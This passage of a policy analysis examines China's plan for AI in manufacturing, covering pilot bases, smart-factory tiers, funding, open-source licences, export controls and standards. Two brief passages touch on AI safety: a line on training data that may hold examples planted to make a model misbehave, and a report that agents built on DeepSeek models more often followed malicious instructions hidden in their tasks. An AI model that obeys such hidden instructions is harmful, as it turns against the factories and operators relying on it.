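A pilot base lets developers test under realistic conditions before a customer takes the risk. One start-up told Zhejiang Daily that its robot picked up every object in the laboratory but kept missing on a real production line. At the robot base in Hangzhou, engineers vary the lighting and the position of objects until the robot can handle the changes. The petrochemical base in Ningbo tests existing models in a production environment and leaves the final operation to a person. Its managers say chemical companies are willing to use AI but fear the consequences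 of a wrong decision.

The bases for heavy industry are too new to have produced much. One for metallurgy opened in Nanjing on 15 June 2026 to build datasets, models, software tools and a test platform for the steel industry, Nanjing Daily reported. Another, for industrial software, opened in Jinan eight days later, according to the news site Jiemian.

According to the technology site ITHome, the Ministry of Commerce recommended a base for home appliances, the National Development and Reform Commission approved it, and the appliance maker Haier leads it with universities and other companies. Haier knows what appliance makers need to test, but its competitors may not want to bring it their unreleased products. An article in Economic Daily proposes having specialised third parties run the bases, which would reduce this problem.

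People's Posts and Telecommunications News makes the usual argument for pilot testing, that more than 80% of research results succeed in industry after a pilot test, compared with about 30% without one. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because developers take their most promising work to pilot sites and drop projects that fail there. The figures also cover research in general, so they may not hold for AI.

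A better argument is that firms can share the cost. Suppose a test centre costs 6 million yuan a year to run. If it tests 200 products a year, each test costs 30,000 yuan, which a small firm might pay, but if it tests only 20, each costs 300,000 yuan.

Economic Daily reports that many bases offer similar services, lack a clear way to make money and have weak links to the companies that should use them. If two neighbouring cities build the same kind of test centre, they split the customers and the price of a test roughly doubles. The newspaper advises places with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of building a full set of facilities themselves. A later Economic Daily article proposes vouchers for pilot tests. These would help small appliance makers, which can't afford their own reliability and privacy testing, but they wouldn't fill two centres if there is only enough work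 for one.

### Smart-factory tiers

The smart-factory scheme has four tiers. In Guizhou's draft plan, a basic factory automates its core processes and installs simple management software, and an advanced one connects its design, production and sales data. An excellent factory coordinates all these activities, and a leading factory tries out new ways of manufacturing. Under Jiangsu's scoring guide, a manufacturer that gives its factory 60 points for digitalisation can consider applying for the basic tier, and the thresholds for the other three are 70, 80 and 90.

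The number of advanced factories had risen to more than 13,000 by the end of September 2026, according to 中国网's *我国拟新增34家领航级智能工厂* (2026). On 26 October, MIIT proposed adding 34 factories to the 15 in the top tier. The 34 include plants owned by Lenovo, Shougang Jingtang and the carmaker Xiaomi.

Lenovo's factory in Hefei handles 8,000 orders a day, most of them for fewer than five computers. Its software has cut the time it takes to draw up a production plan from six hours to 90 seconds. These figures come from an article on the investor portal CNFOL that covers three Lenovo projects and reads partly like promotion. The article also links digital technology at the generator maker Harbin Electric Machinery to a 17.35% rise in sales, although strong demand for generators could also explain the increase.

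Even if every figure is right, most factories couldn't copy Lenovo because they lack the connected data that scheduling software needs. A typical firm would learn more from a factory one level above its own. Liu Qing of Renmin University told CNFOL that most companies are still at the stage of "partial application", using AI for separate jobs.

### The sector guide: steel, cars and medicines

The plan's first appendix adapts the approach to each industry. Steel, cars and pharmaceuticals show how much the work differs.

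| Sector | Main uses of AI in the guide | How soon a firm can check the result | What other firms can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Process control and scheduling across the whole works | After each batch | The model, adapted to local ore and equipment |
| Cars | Styling, simulation, flexible production and vehicle testing | Within days on the line, after years for a new car | Inspection systems and design software |
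| Pharmaceuticals | Finding drug targets, designing molecules, planning synthesis and managing supply | After years of clinical trials | The method, but usually not the drug |

In steel, the guide calls for a series of models covering the entire production process, because a gain at one step can be lost at the next. If a converter finishes ten minutes before the casting machine is ready, the liquid steel cools in the meantime. At one degree a minute, the plant may have to reheat it by ten degrees. A system that schedules both machines together avoids the wait.

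Carmakers make many versions of each car and replace it every few years, so the guide starts with design. One aim is to simulate drag, or air resistance, while designers change the body. A detailed simulation may take hours. Engineers can run several hundred, train a model on the results and use it to estimate the drag of thousands of other shapes in seconds. They then simulate the best few in detail, because the model's estimates may be wrong for unusual shapes. Cutting a car's drag coefficient from 0.25 to 0.23 reduces air resistance by 8% if the frontal area stays the same.

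For production, the guide recommends "process islands", separate work areas that a factory can rearrange. On a conventional line, if one car in five needs an extra three-minute job, the factory must either slow the whole line or add stations that stand idle for the other four. With islands, only the cars that need the job go to that station, though software has to route the cars to avoid congestion. Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases AI "Industry Roadmap," Automotive Listed as Key Empowerment Area* (2026) notes that the plan also calls for carmakers to trace quality over a vehicle's whole life.

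In pharmaceuticals, AI is supposed to save laboratory work. If a library of a million molecules contained 100 that act on a protein involved in a disease, a random sample of 1,000 would include an active molecule only about one time in ten. A model that ranked the library and put 30 of the active molecules in its top 1,000 would give chemists 30 leads for the same amount of testing.

Most of those leads will still fail because they are toxic or don't help patients, and the trials that reveal this take years. A drug company can therefore show faster screening by the end of 2027, but it is unlikely to have a new medicine that it started under the plan. The guide also includes supply-chain software for drug companies, which could reduce shortages and expired stock much sooner.

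### The catalogue of 1,000 scenarios

MIIT's October 2026 catalogue lists more than 1,000 AI uses across 20 industrial fields. Research institutes and companies compiled it from real production. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, told CCTV that they had sorted the entries by maturity.

| Class | Meaning | Sensible response from a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion (推广级) | The use works reliably and others can copy it | Visit a user and ask for a price |
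| Verification (验证级) | A trial has succeeded, but the use needs wider application | Run a trial on its own data |
| Research (攻关级) | Developers still have technical problems to solve | Wait, or join the research |

The catalogue's 1,000 scenarios are twice the number the plan aims to spread, but they include uses that are still in trials or research. Wei also said that nearly half of AI uses are stuck in trials. CCTV reported in November that more than 1,000 scenarios had been "built" in 20 industries, which matches the catalogue so closely that it is probably the same count. If so, some of the scenarios that officials describe as built don't work reliably yet.

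Wei's figure apparently covers AI uses in general. If it also applied to the catalogue, 48% of 1,000 entries would be in trials, leaving 520. Officials could then declare the target met, but some of the 520 might be research projects that haven't reached a trial, and others might run in only one factory. CCTV's report doesn't give the number in each class.

Even the number of scenarios in the promotion class would be an incomplete measure. China would meet its target if 500 scenarios each spread to two firms, for 1,000 installations, but would miss it by 90% if 50 scenarios each spread to 400 firms, for 20,000 installations. The most useful count is the number of firms still using each scenario a year after installing it, preferably after any subsidy has ended.

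The size of a scenario also varies. Guangdong's first list of AI scenarios, from April 2025, has only ten for manufacturing, and a single entry for electronics covers component design, chip layout and production monitoring. Aluminum Corporation of China alone counts more than 100. An official can raise the total by dividing the same work into more scenarios.

The catalogue may be more useful for preventing bad purchases than for measuring progress. If it lists an AI use as still in the research class, a factory manager has a reason to refuse a supplier who describes that use as finished. This works only if the compilers downgrade uses that fail elsewhere as well as upgrading those that succeed.

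### Where the money comes from

The largest sum connected with the plan is the 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the National AI Industry Investment Fund, but this money isn't new. Company records show that the fund dates from January 2025, almost a year before the plan, and that the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund supplied nearly all its capital.

The fund buys stakes in companies, so it can help a model developer grow, but it won't buy cameras for a parts factory. It is also small compared with investment in manufacturing. Investment in printed circuit boards alone reached about 169 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily, nearly three times the size of the fund.

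Local governments pay for more of the adoption. The plan encourages them to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which cover part of a firm's bill for computing power or a model. The measures that the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization published in July 2026 include these limits:

| Purpose | Maximum support |
|---|---|
| Renting computing power to develop or use industrial models and agents | 40 million yuan |
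| Using another company's model in industry | 5 million yuan |
| Buying training data | 5 million yuan |
| Building a pilot base for AI in manufacturing | 20 million yuan |
| Becoming a model firm that uses AI throughout its operations | 20 million yuan |

Large developers will benefit most from the first subsidy. If the city paid 30% of the rent, a firm would have to spend 133 million yuan to reach the limit. The firm must also rent from an unrelated supplier, which stops it from collecting the subsidy on payments to its own subsidiary.

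Shanghai's measures include no total budget, so the limits don't show how much the city will spend. In August 2025, the city had already promised vouchers for models, computing and training data, so the 2026 measures may partly continue existing spending.

Chongqing relies more on loans. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization plans to extend interest subsidies for technical upgrades and to let banks consider a factory's production data when they assess its credit. On a loan of 10 million yuan, a subsidy of two percentage points saves the borrower 200,000 yuan a year. The subsidy costs the city much less than a large grant, and firms are less likely to buy equipment they don't need because they have to repay the loan, but it does little for firms that can't borrow.

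State-owned firms help fund the spread of AI as customers. The plan encourages them to open their factories to large-scale uses of AI, and promotes policies for first-of-a-kind machines, materials and software. Factories hesitate to buy equipment with no record of reliability, so since 2015 the central government has subsidised insurance that pays the buyer if such equipment fails. The buyer still pays most of the purchase price from its investment budget, which it might otherwise have spent on conventional machines.

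| Source of money | New with the plan? | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | No, set up in January 2025 | AI companies that sell shares to it |
| Central government programmes | No, the plan coordinates "existing funding channels" | Firms that win projects |
| Shanghai's subsidies | Partly, but the city gives no total | Model developers, manufacturers and pilot bases |
| Chongqing's loan subsidies | An extension of existing support | Firms that can borrow |
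| Orders from state-owned firms | Mostly existing investment budgets | AI and equipment suppliers |

### Small firms

Small manufacturers have the most to gain from cheap copies, because installing a system costs about as much in a small factory as in a large one. If a system costs 300,000 yuan to install and saves 0.5% of production costs, a factory with annual production costs of 500 million yuan saves 2.5 million a year and recovers the installation cost in about six weeks. A factory with annual production costs of 10 million yuan saves 50,000 a year and needs six years, by which time the system may be obsolete.

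A voucher covering half the price would cut the small firm's wait to three years, while a standard product priced at 60,000 yuan would cut it to just over a year without a subsidy. Vouchers can help suppliers find their first small customers, but standard products that need little adjustment probably matter more in the long run.

The plan supports small firms through an existing national programme for their digital transformation and calls for public services and faster copying of AI applications. Shanghai's measures promote products that are "small, fast, light and precise" and encourage cloud platforms to offer free trials of industrial agents. A free trial is useful for an agent that reads documents, but it doesn't cover the sensors, data and engineer's time that make up most of the cost of an agent that controls a machine.

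Large customers could also help. Shanghai names big firms as "chain leaders" that are supposed to help their suppliers adopt AI, and had added a third group of 21 by January 2026, according to China Securities Journal. A carmaker can negotiate one price for an inspection system on behalf of 50 parts makers. But it can also require them to install the system and then keep the savings by paying less for parts, and the plan doesn't protect suppliers against that.

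### Shanghai and Chongqing

Shanghai and Chongqing have set quite different goals. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued a three-year plan in August 2025, while Chongqing's plan runs to 2027.

| | Shanghai | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | 3,000 manufacturers using AI | 90% of larger firms using digital design tools |
| Showcase factories | About 10 | 40 "future factories", plus 40 in the top two national tiers |
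| Shared technology | 10 benchmark industry models | 30 "industry brains" |
| Scenarios | 100 for wider use | "A group" |
| Suppliers | 100 benchmark products and about five general service providers | No number |

Shanghai puts more weight on the number of firms using AI. It needs to add about 1,000 a year to reach its target of 3,000, and its plan doesn't define use, so a factory where office staff consult a chatbot might qualify. By January 2026 the city had chosen its first ten model firms, in sectors such as shipbuilding, steel and semiconductors, and they had identified 50 problems for AI to solve. Starting from problems at particular factories is a good way to avoid useless projects, but ten firms is a small fraction of the target.

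Chongqing focuses more on infrastructure. It is building industry brains, which are shared platforms that collect a sector's data, models and software, and future factories connect to them. If 20 motorcycle parts makers used the same platform, they could share the cost of a model that none could afford alone. But the city could build 30 platforms and find that companies keep their data to themselves, as competing steelmakers tend to do.

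The eight bodies don't appear to have published each province's share of the 500 scenarios or 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Local officials set their own quotas, and they have reason to aim high because their superiors compare them with officials elsewhere. Shanghai's goal is 100 scenarios, so five cities that reached the same goal would meet the national target.

Industries receive quotas too. The government's digital plan for the machinery industry calls for at least 200 excellent smart factories by 2027. All industries together had just over 500 in September 2026. Poorer provinces can take longer. Guizhou's draft sets a 2030 target for spreading basic and advanced smart factories and a 2035 target for excellent ones. That seems realistic, and better for Guizhou's factories than rushing to buy equipment they aren't ready to use.

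### Duplication and price wars

Besides blind trend-following, the experts who commented on the October catalogue pointed to repeated projects and the difficulty of transferring what worked elsewhere. The plan tries to prevent unnecessary purchases mainly through the self-assessment in its guide for firms. Experts quoted by China Securities Journal say that a firm that gains nothing from AI won't invest again, so a badly chosen first project can waste money and also prevent later investment. Local quotas work against the self-assessment, because an official who has to report 3,000 users gains nothing when a firm decides it doesn't need AI.

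To reduce duplication, the plan offers shared models, pilot bases and published solutions that others can reuse. A steelmaker can also check the catalogue for an existing system before paying for another. But the pilot bases are starting to duplicate one another, and Hebei's 65 industrial models show how easily software can be duplicated too. The National Development and Reform Commission limits the number of national bases by requiring its approval, but provinces and cities continue to add their own.

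A single sentence in the plan deals with price wars, directing officials to guide companies towards "complementary advantages" and prevent "rat race" competition, the Chinese term for a contest in which many similar firms exhaust themselves. AI suppliers have already had a price war. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its language models by 97% as its rivals also cut prices. Humanoid robot makers could be next, since the National Development and Reform Commission warned in November 2025 that China had more than 150 of them and that many of their products were alike.

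Low prices benefit a factory unless its supplier goes bankrupt and nobody maintains the system. Buyers can protect themselves by keeping their own data and choosing software that another company can service. The sentence in the plan contains no further help for them. Many cities subsidize the same kinds of product, which makes a glut more likely.

AI can also intensify price wars among the manufacturers that use it. If every steelmaker cuts its costs by 20 yuan a tonne while the market has too much steel, competition will push prices down by a similar amount, and customers will get most of the saving. A company may still have to adopt the system because its costs would otherwise be 20 yuan a tonne higher than its rivals'. The profits that early adopters report are therefore a poor guide to what later adopters will earn.

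### Candidates for global influence

The plan doesn't name the two or three globally influential firms it calls for. Huawei is the strongest candidate. It sells AI chips, servers, cloud services and models, and it works directly with steelmakers and other manufacturers. Its influence abroad is less certain, because it can't make enough AI chips even for China, and US restrictions make many foreign buyers wary.

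Alibaba is also a strong candidate, since developers around the world build on its Qwen models and it has its own cloud and chip businesses. DeepSeek's models are widely used abroad too, but the company is small and doesn't install systems in factories. The government could name all three today if it judges influence by models, but the choice is much harder if it means technology used in factories. People's Posts and Telecommunications News acknowledges that China still has weaknesses in core industrial software, advanced sensors and control systems, where foreign companies such as Siemens are strong.

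A dominant firm would also make copying easier, because service providers could build for one set of tools. Its customers would then find it hard to leave if it raised prices, and small factories would have the least power to object.

### The next smart-manufacturing policy

MIIT is already preparing a successor to parts of this work. In September 2026, vice-minister Xin Guobin said a new generation of intelligent manufacturing would be a priority, according to China Daily's *China to further prioritize AI-driven manufacturing* (2026). On 20 October, the ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, outlined the policy it was drafting, but it doesn't appear to have published the text by early December.

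CCTV reports four lines of work: smart factories, intelligent equipment, technology and its application, and international cooperation. The work on smart factories sets different tasks for different tiers. Basic and advanced factories are to strengthen their digital systems and use AI more in design, production, management and after-sales service. Excellent and leading factories are to experiment with new system architectures and ways of manufacturing. This division is sensible because a factory without connected machines has no use for an experimental architecture, but it assigns no task to small workshops below the basic tier.

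The plan's technology work includes an "industrial intelligent operating system", which would help data, models, software and machines from different suppliers work together. If it succeeded, a factory could copy a system without rebuilding every connection. Chinese firms would also share solutions through groups such as BRICS and help partner countries build smart factories.

Wang gave no budget, date or numerical targets. Shanghai has again moved before the national government. By 12 October it had launched its own programme for new-generation smart manufacturing, with 19 tasks, according to the business news service Yicai.

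## Building an open-source ecosystem and setting standards

Factories can copy an AI system more cheaply if its parts fit together and are free to reuse. Tasks 15 and 16 of the plan promote this through technical standards and open source, while tasks 20 and 21 cover selling the results abroad.

### What can be open

A developer can publish several parts of a model, and each is useful for something different.

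| Part | What a factory can do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Run the model on its own servers and fine-tune it |
| Code | Operate the model and, if the training code is included, repeat the developer's method |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or rebuild it without bad examples |
| Licence | Do all this legally, and perhaps sell the result |

Leading Chinese developers usually release open-weight models, publishing the parameters, the code for running the model and a technical paper, but not the training data. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, defines open-source AI more strictly, also requiring the training code and enough information about the data to build an equivalent system. Most factories can manage without the training data, but they can't check it for examples planted to make the model misbehave.

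The licences are generous. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and Alibaba chose the similar Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, has a modified MIT licence that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their product. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used the MIT licence for GLM-5 and had published GLM-5.3's parameters by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

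A free model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory at four bits each, so it needs at least four Nvidia H200s. Most factories will do better with the smaller Qwen models, some of which run on one ordinary accelerator.

### Communities, licences and links to factories

MIIT wants high-quality open-source communities and a set of projects covering models, datasets and agents. It also wants developer conferences and campus tours. The OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit founded by Chinese companies, has organised such events since 2023 to recruit student programmers. The plan doesn't give a number for any of these goals.

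The order for new licences addresses a real problem, because the common ones were written for software. Suppose a steelmaker trains a small model to imitate an open one, using a dataset whose owner forbids commercial use, and then sells the small model. The common licences don't clearly settle whether the small model counts as a copy of the large one, or whether the dataset's terms carry over to it. China already has its own software licence, Mulan, which the Open Source Initiative approved in 2020. But the leading Chinese AI developers still mostly use MIT and Apache, which foreign lawyers know.

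The plan also has officials connect open-source communities with cloud companies and with the service providers that install AI. A provider might take an open vision model, fine-tune it on one factory's pictures of scratches, and report faults in the code to the project so that other users get the fix. Factories have less reason to share the fine-tuned parameters, which could reveal something about their products. The shared code may therefore improve much faster than the shared industrial models.

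TMTPost reported that MIIT, at its October meeting in Hangzhou, called for a "Chinese open-source system" with stronger infrastructure and for better national AI open-source communities.

### Why Beijing and Chinese firms favour open release

Open release helps China become more self-reliant, even though it also shares Chinese technology with other countries. Once a Chinese factory has downloaded a model, it can keep using it even if a foreign government restricts access or the supplier goes bankrupt.

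Releasing models openly also saves time on scarce chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 12 days on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. If ten companies each trained a similar model from scratch, they would occupy the same cluster for nearly four months. If one of them released its model openly, the other nine could use their share of that time for fine-tuning or other work.

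Developers gain users by making their models open. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by a German research institute that studies China, explains that American companies left an opening by keeping their best models closed, and that Chinese companies opened theirs to attract researchers and developers worldwide. Alibaba can then sell those users cloud services. Open parameters also reassure foreign customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese server.

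The drawback is that anyone can sell access to an open model without paying for its development. If training costs 100 million yuan and the developer earns one yuan for every million tokens it processes, it must process 100 trillion tokens to recover the cost, as many as the supply chain agents at ZTE's site would use in 30 years. A rival that skipped the training can charge less and still make money. This is why some companies open their smaller models and sell access to the largest. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, and ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. Keeping the largest models closed makes little difference to a factory that needs a small inspection model.

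### Limits on release in 2026

Beijing began to consider restrictions in the summer. The commerce ministry held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

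That same month, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this line because Xi's next point was about risk and control. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Most other AI technology would remain free to export, and the draft's rules for open source are mild.

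| Type of export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Not covered |
| Publishing a listed technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Light models running on a local device | Not covered |
| A restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
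| A restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

According to CCTV, the commerce ministry's spokesperson described automatic licences as close to "export on filing". The same spokesperson explained the rules on websites, apps and local installation to Xinhua.

The draft could affect industrial AI more than chatbots. A foreign chemical plant may want a large model on its own servers, for speed and secrecy, and this would require a licence if the model is restricted. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), which cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV. MIIT has sorted industrial data into these classes since 2023. Pictures of scratched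 steel are unlikely to count as important, but records from a power grid or a rare-earth plant might. The programmes that train models on Chinese production data could therefore make some of those models harder to sell abroad.

Exporters had to start registering on the day of the announcement. The ministries' notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price as the information to provide. It describes a filing and doesn't mention approval. But Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and thereby "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval. If officials can refuse to register an exporter, registration is already a licence in practice.

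The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final list by early December. For now, Chinese companies are still releasing open models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing hasn't stopped these releases but is showing that it could.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has cycled between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China is. If that pattern holds, leaders who feel secure in China's lead may see less need for open release.

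### Four measures of a "globally leading" ecosystem

Of four plausible measures for the plan's open-source target, China is ahead on two, behind on one and dependent on foreigners for the last.

| Measure | Evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Chinese models 17%, American models 16%, in the year to August 2025 | China slightly ahead |
| Models built on others | 63% of new ones in September 2025 had a Chinese base | China far ahead |
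| Capability | Chinese models on average seven months behind the American frontier from 2023 to early 2026 | China first among open models, second overall |
| Hosting sites and software tools | Hugging Face, GitHub and PyTorch all began in American companies | United States ahead |

The download shares come from a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. Download totals can overstate or understate how widely a model is used. A test server that fetches a model ten times a day adds 3,650 downloads a year, and a manufacturer can copy a model to 100 plants after downloading it once.

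Stanford researchers, including Webster, published the 63% figure for derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model. Alibaba counts more than 180,000 derivatives of Qwen. Many are trivial, such as compressed versions of the same model uploaded by different people, which raise the count but add no new ability. Still, the count shows which models developers choose to work on. MERICS noted in 2025 that Qwen was China's largest open model family and, by some metrics, the world's.

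China's lead is much wider in derivatives than in downloads. One reason may be that individual users and community groups publish many of the models people download. A compressed Qwen model published by a user in Brazil could count as a Chinese derivative without its downloads counting as Chinese.

Chinese models dominate the capability rankings of open models, but MERICS considers the best models overall to be Western and closed. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months. A lag of that size hardly matters for reading a maintenance manual, but it matters more for agents that carry out long tasks.

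China is weakest in its control of the infrastructure. Its developers publish on Hugging Face to reach foreigners, although China restricts access to the site at home, according to MERICS. Inside China, they use alternatives such as Alibaba's ModelScope. They also rely heavily on PyTorch, a model-building toolkit created by Meta and now run by a foundation. Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle do the same job but have far fewer users abroad.

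China's dependence on Hugging Face is more serious than its dependence on PyTorch. PyTorch's code is open, so Chinese programmers can keep their copies and develop them further. But if Washington ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, China would immediately lose its main route to foreign developers and its high download count, even though the models would be as good as before.

None of the four measures counts the factories that use an open model in production. The ministry could publish that number, which would show whether the links in task 16 work.

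### How China makes a technical standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a format for sensor data or a method for testing a model. In China, a company or institute proposes a standard, and the national standards body decides whether to start the project. A working group writes a draft and usually gives the public 60 days to comment. The responsible committee then votes. To pass, the draft needs at least two-thirds of those voting in favour and no more than a quarter against. The government then publishes the approved standard.

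Most AI standards are voluntary national standards, marked GB/T, or industry standards, such as MIIT's YD/T series. The government aims to complete a national standard in 18 months on average. A project that starts in December 2026 would therefore finish around June 2028, so the national standards that matter for the 2027 targets must already be in progress. Industry standards can take less time.

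The plan names five groups that are to do the work.

| Group | Main subject |
|---|---|
| MIIT's AI standardisation committee | Industry standards for AI |
| National committee TC609 | Data |
| AI subcommittee of TC28 | General national standards for AI |
| Chip working group of TC599 | AI chips |
| Working group on emerging technology in TC260 | Security |

Dividing the work this way puts specialists on each subject, but it also produces overlaps, such as the mismatched risk grades from MIIT and TC260. The plan calls for more cooperation across fields but does not specify which group decides when two disagree.

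By October 2026, MIIT had encouraged companies and institutes to develop nearly 200 standards for key AI technologies, CCTV reported. The ministry gave no breakdown, and the Chinese verb (研制) can include unfinished drafts. The best guide to the standards' content is the framework that MIIT and three other bodies issued in 2024, which covers basic terms and tests, chips and data, core technologies such as large models, products, uses in industry, and security. It called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, so the figure of nearly 200 must reflect a broader definition or include older work. In October, a vice-minister was still asking officials to speed up the framework's 2026 edition.

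A carmaker that requires every inspection system to store pictures in one standard format can replace a supplier without converting millions of files. Small suppliers also benefit because they can sell the same product to several carmakers. The plan's "AI Standards Tour" is meant to explain standards to these suppliers. A standard based on one large company's existing product is less useful because it gives that company a head start.

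### From Chinese to international standards

Chinese experts can propose a national standard to an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO handles AI in a joint subcommittee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the Chinese counterpart of that subcommittee is TC28's AI subcommittee. Other countries must first agree to start the project and send experts, who often change the text a great deal. Each country then has one vote on the final draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

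If 32 countries vote, nine can defeat a draft. A group the size of BRICS, which has about ten members, could block a standard if all of them took part, but it couldn't pass one alone. China therefore needs support from Europe and other industrial countries to turn its domestic standards into international ones.

Getting Chinese technology into international standards would help exporters because World Trade Organization members are supposed to base their technical regulations on those standards where suitable ones exist. A Chinese camera maker whose data format became an ISO standard would have less to redesign for each market. The 2024 framework called for Chinese participation in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, though a company can participate just by commenting on someone else's draft. Under the draft export rules, technology that Chinese experts share while working on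 international standards would also receive licences automatically.

A specification can spread faster through popular software than through a standards committee. Anthropic's protocol for connecting AI agents to tools became common because developers used it, without a vote by any country. If foreign factories build on Qwen, they will also adopt Alibaba's formats and tools. China's open models may therefore give it more influence over technical standards than its seats on committees do.

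### Selling industrial AI abroad

The plan encourages companies to adapt their AI products to each country. It also promises help with technical tests and certificates, and "overseas editions" of the In-Depth Tour, which introduces suppliers to factories.

Adapting a product can be most of the work. To sell a converter model to a steelworks in Indonesia, a Chinese supplier would have to connect it to the plant's controllers, which may come from Siemens, and translate the screens. It would then need the plant's records to retrain the learned correction on local ore and scrap. The model also needs maintenance as conditions drift, so the customer has to keep sending data to the supplier or train its own staff to maintain it. Training staff to do this is easier with an open-weight model.

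Certification is harder in rich markets. From January 2027, new EU machinery rules are due to require an outside assessment of safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning. This requirement could apply to a system that stops a robot when a person comes near, but would not apply to one that only recommends an ore mix.

Chinese officials are working mainly through groups in which developing countries have a large say. The plan lists BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as the G20 and APEC, and calls for a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation. On 20 October MIIT added training, events to match suppliers with buyers, and work on common standards for smart factories, CCTV reported. Standards and sales support each other, because a partner whose first smart factory uses Chinese specifications will find it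 cheaper to buy the second from China too.

Access to technology may also become a benefit of joining the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. China's commerce ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation between members, but it hasn't published what they would receive that other countries can't already download.

### The invitation to foreign investors

Task 20 directs foreign investment towards AI and encourages foreign-owned companies in China to develop generative AI and make products with it. A German machine builder could build a maintenance assistant in Shanghai on an open Chinese model and sell it to Chinese factories. The company would be close to its customers, but it would have to follow Chinese data rules and might not be able to use the same system in Germany.

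Foreigners are welcome to build AI in China, but under the October notice, a Chinese owner of a listed technology must register before a foreign company takes control of the technology.

US rules also discourage investment. Since January 2025, Americans have been banned from investing in some Chinese developers of advanced AI and have had to report other deals. These rules should not apply to a factory that only installs a vision system, so the invitation is most likely to succeed with manufacturers that already operate in China.

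### How foreign governments and firms have responded

Start-ups and research institutes have been the keenest users of Chinese open models. Thorbecke writes that many turned to them as an alternative to Silicon Valley and now worry about losing them. In 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Qwen as fast and cheap, and Singapore's national AI programme chose it as the base for a model of Southeast Asian languages. If Beijing restricted access, these users could keep the models they have downloaded but would not get later versions. That would matter more to a company that sells a chatbot than to a factory whose inspection model already works.

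Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on official devices in early 2025, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app, mainly over concerns about data going to China. A company that runs the open model on its own isolated servers avoids that problem, so a ban on the app isn't evidence that the model is unsafe.

Other risks remain in the model itself. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. An American agency has an interest in showing that American models are safer, and DeepSeek has since released a newer model. But a foreign factory can run a similar test on its own agent before giving it access to machines.

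The US government has also tried to compete in open models, which suggests that it takes China's models seriously as a source of influence. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, partly because these could become the standard for business and research worldwide. OpenAI released two open-weight models the next month.

Chinese companies distrust foreign AI as well. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10 July 2026, The News International reports. The Chinese and US governments still cooperate on some risks, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

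## Measuring industry size, productivity and jobs

The plan calls for China's AI industry to rank among the world's largest, but doesn't specify how to measure its size. Officials use a figure for AI companies' sales from the research institute CAICT. Measuring how AI affects factories' productivity and their workers requires a different kind of evidence.

### What the 1.2 trillion yuan includes

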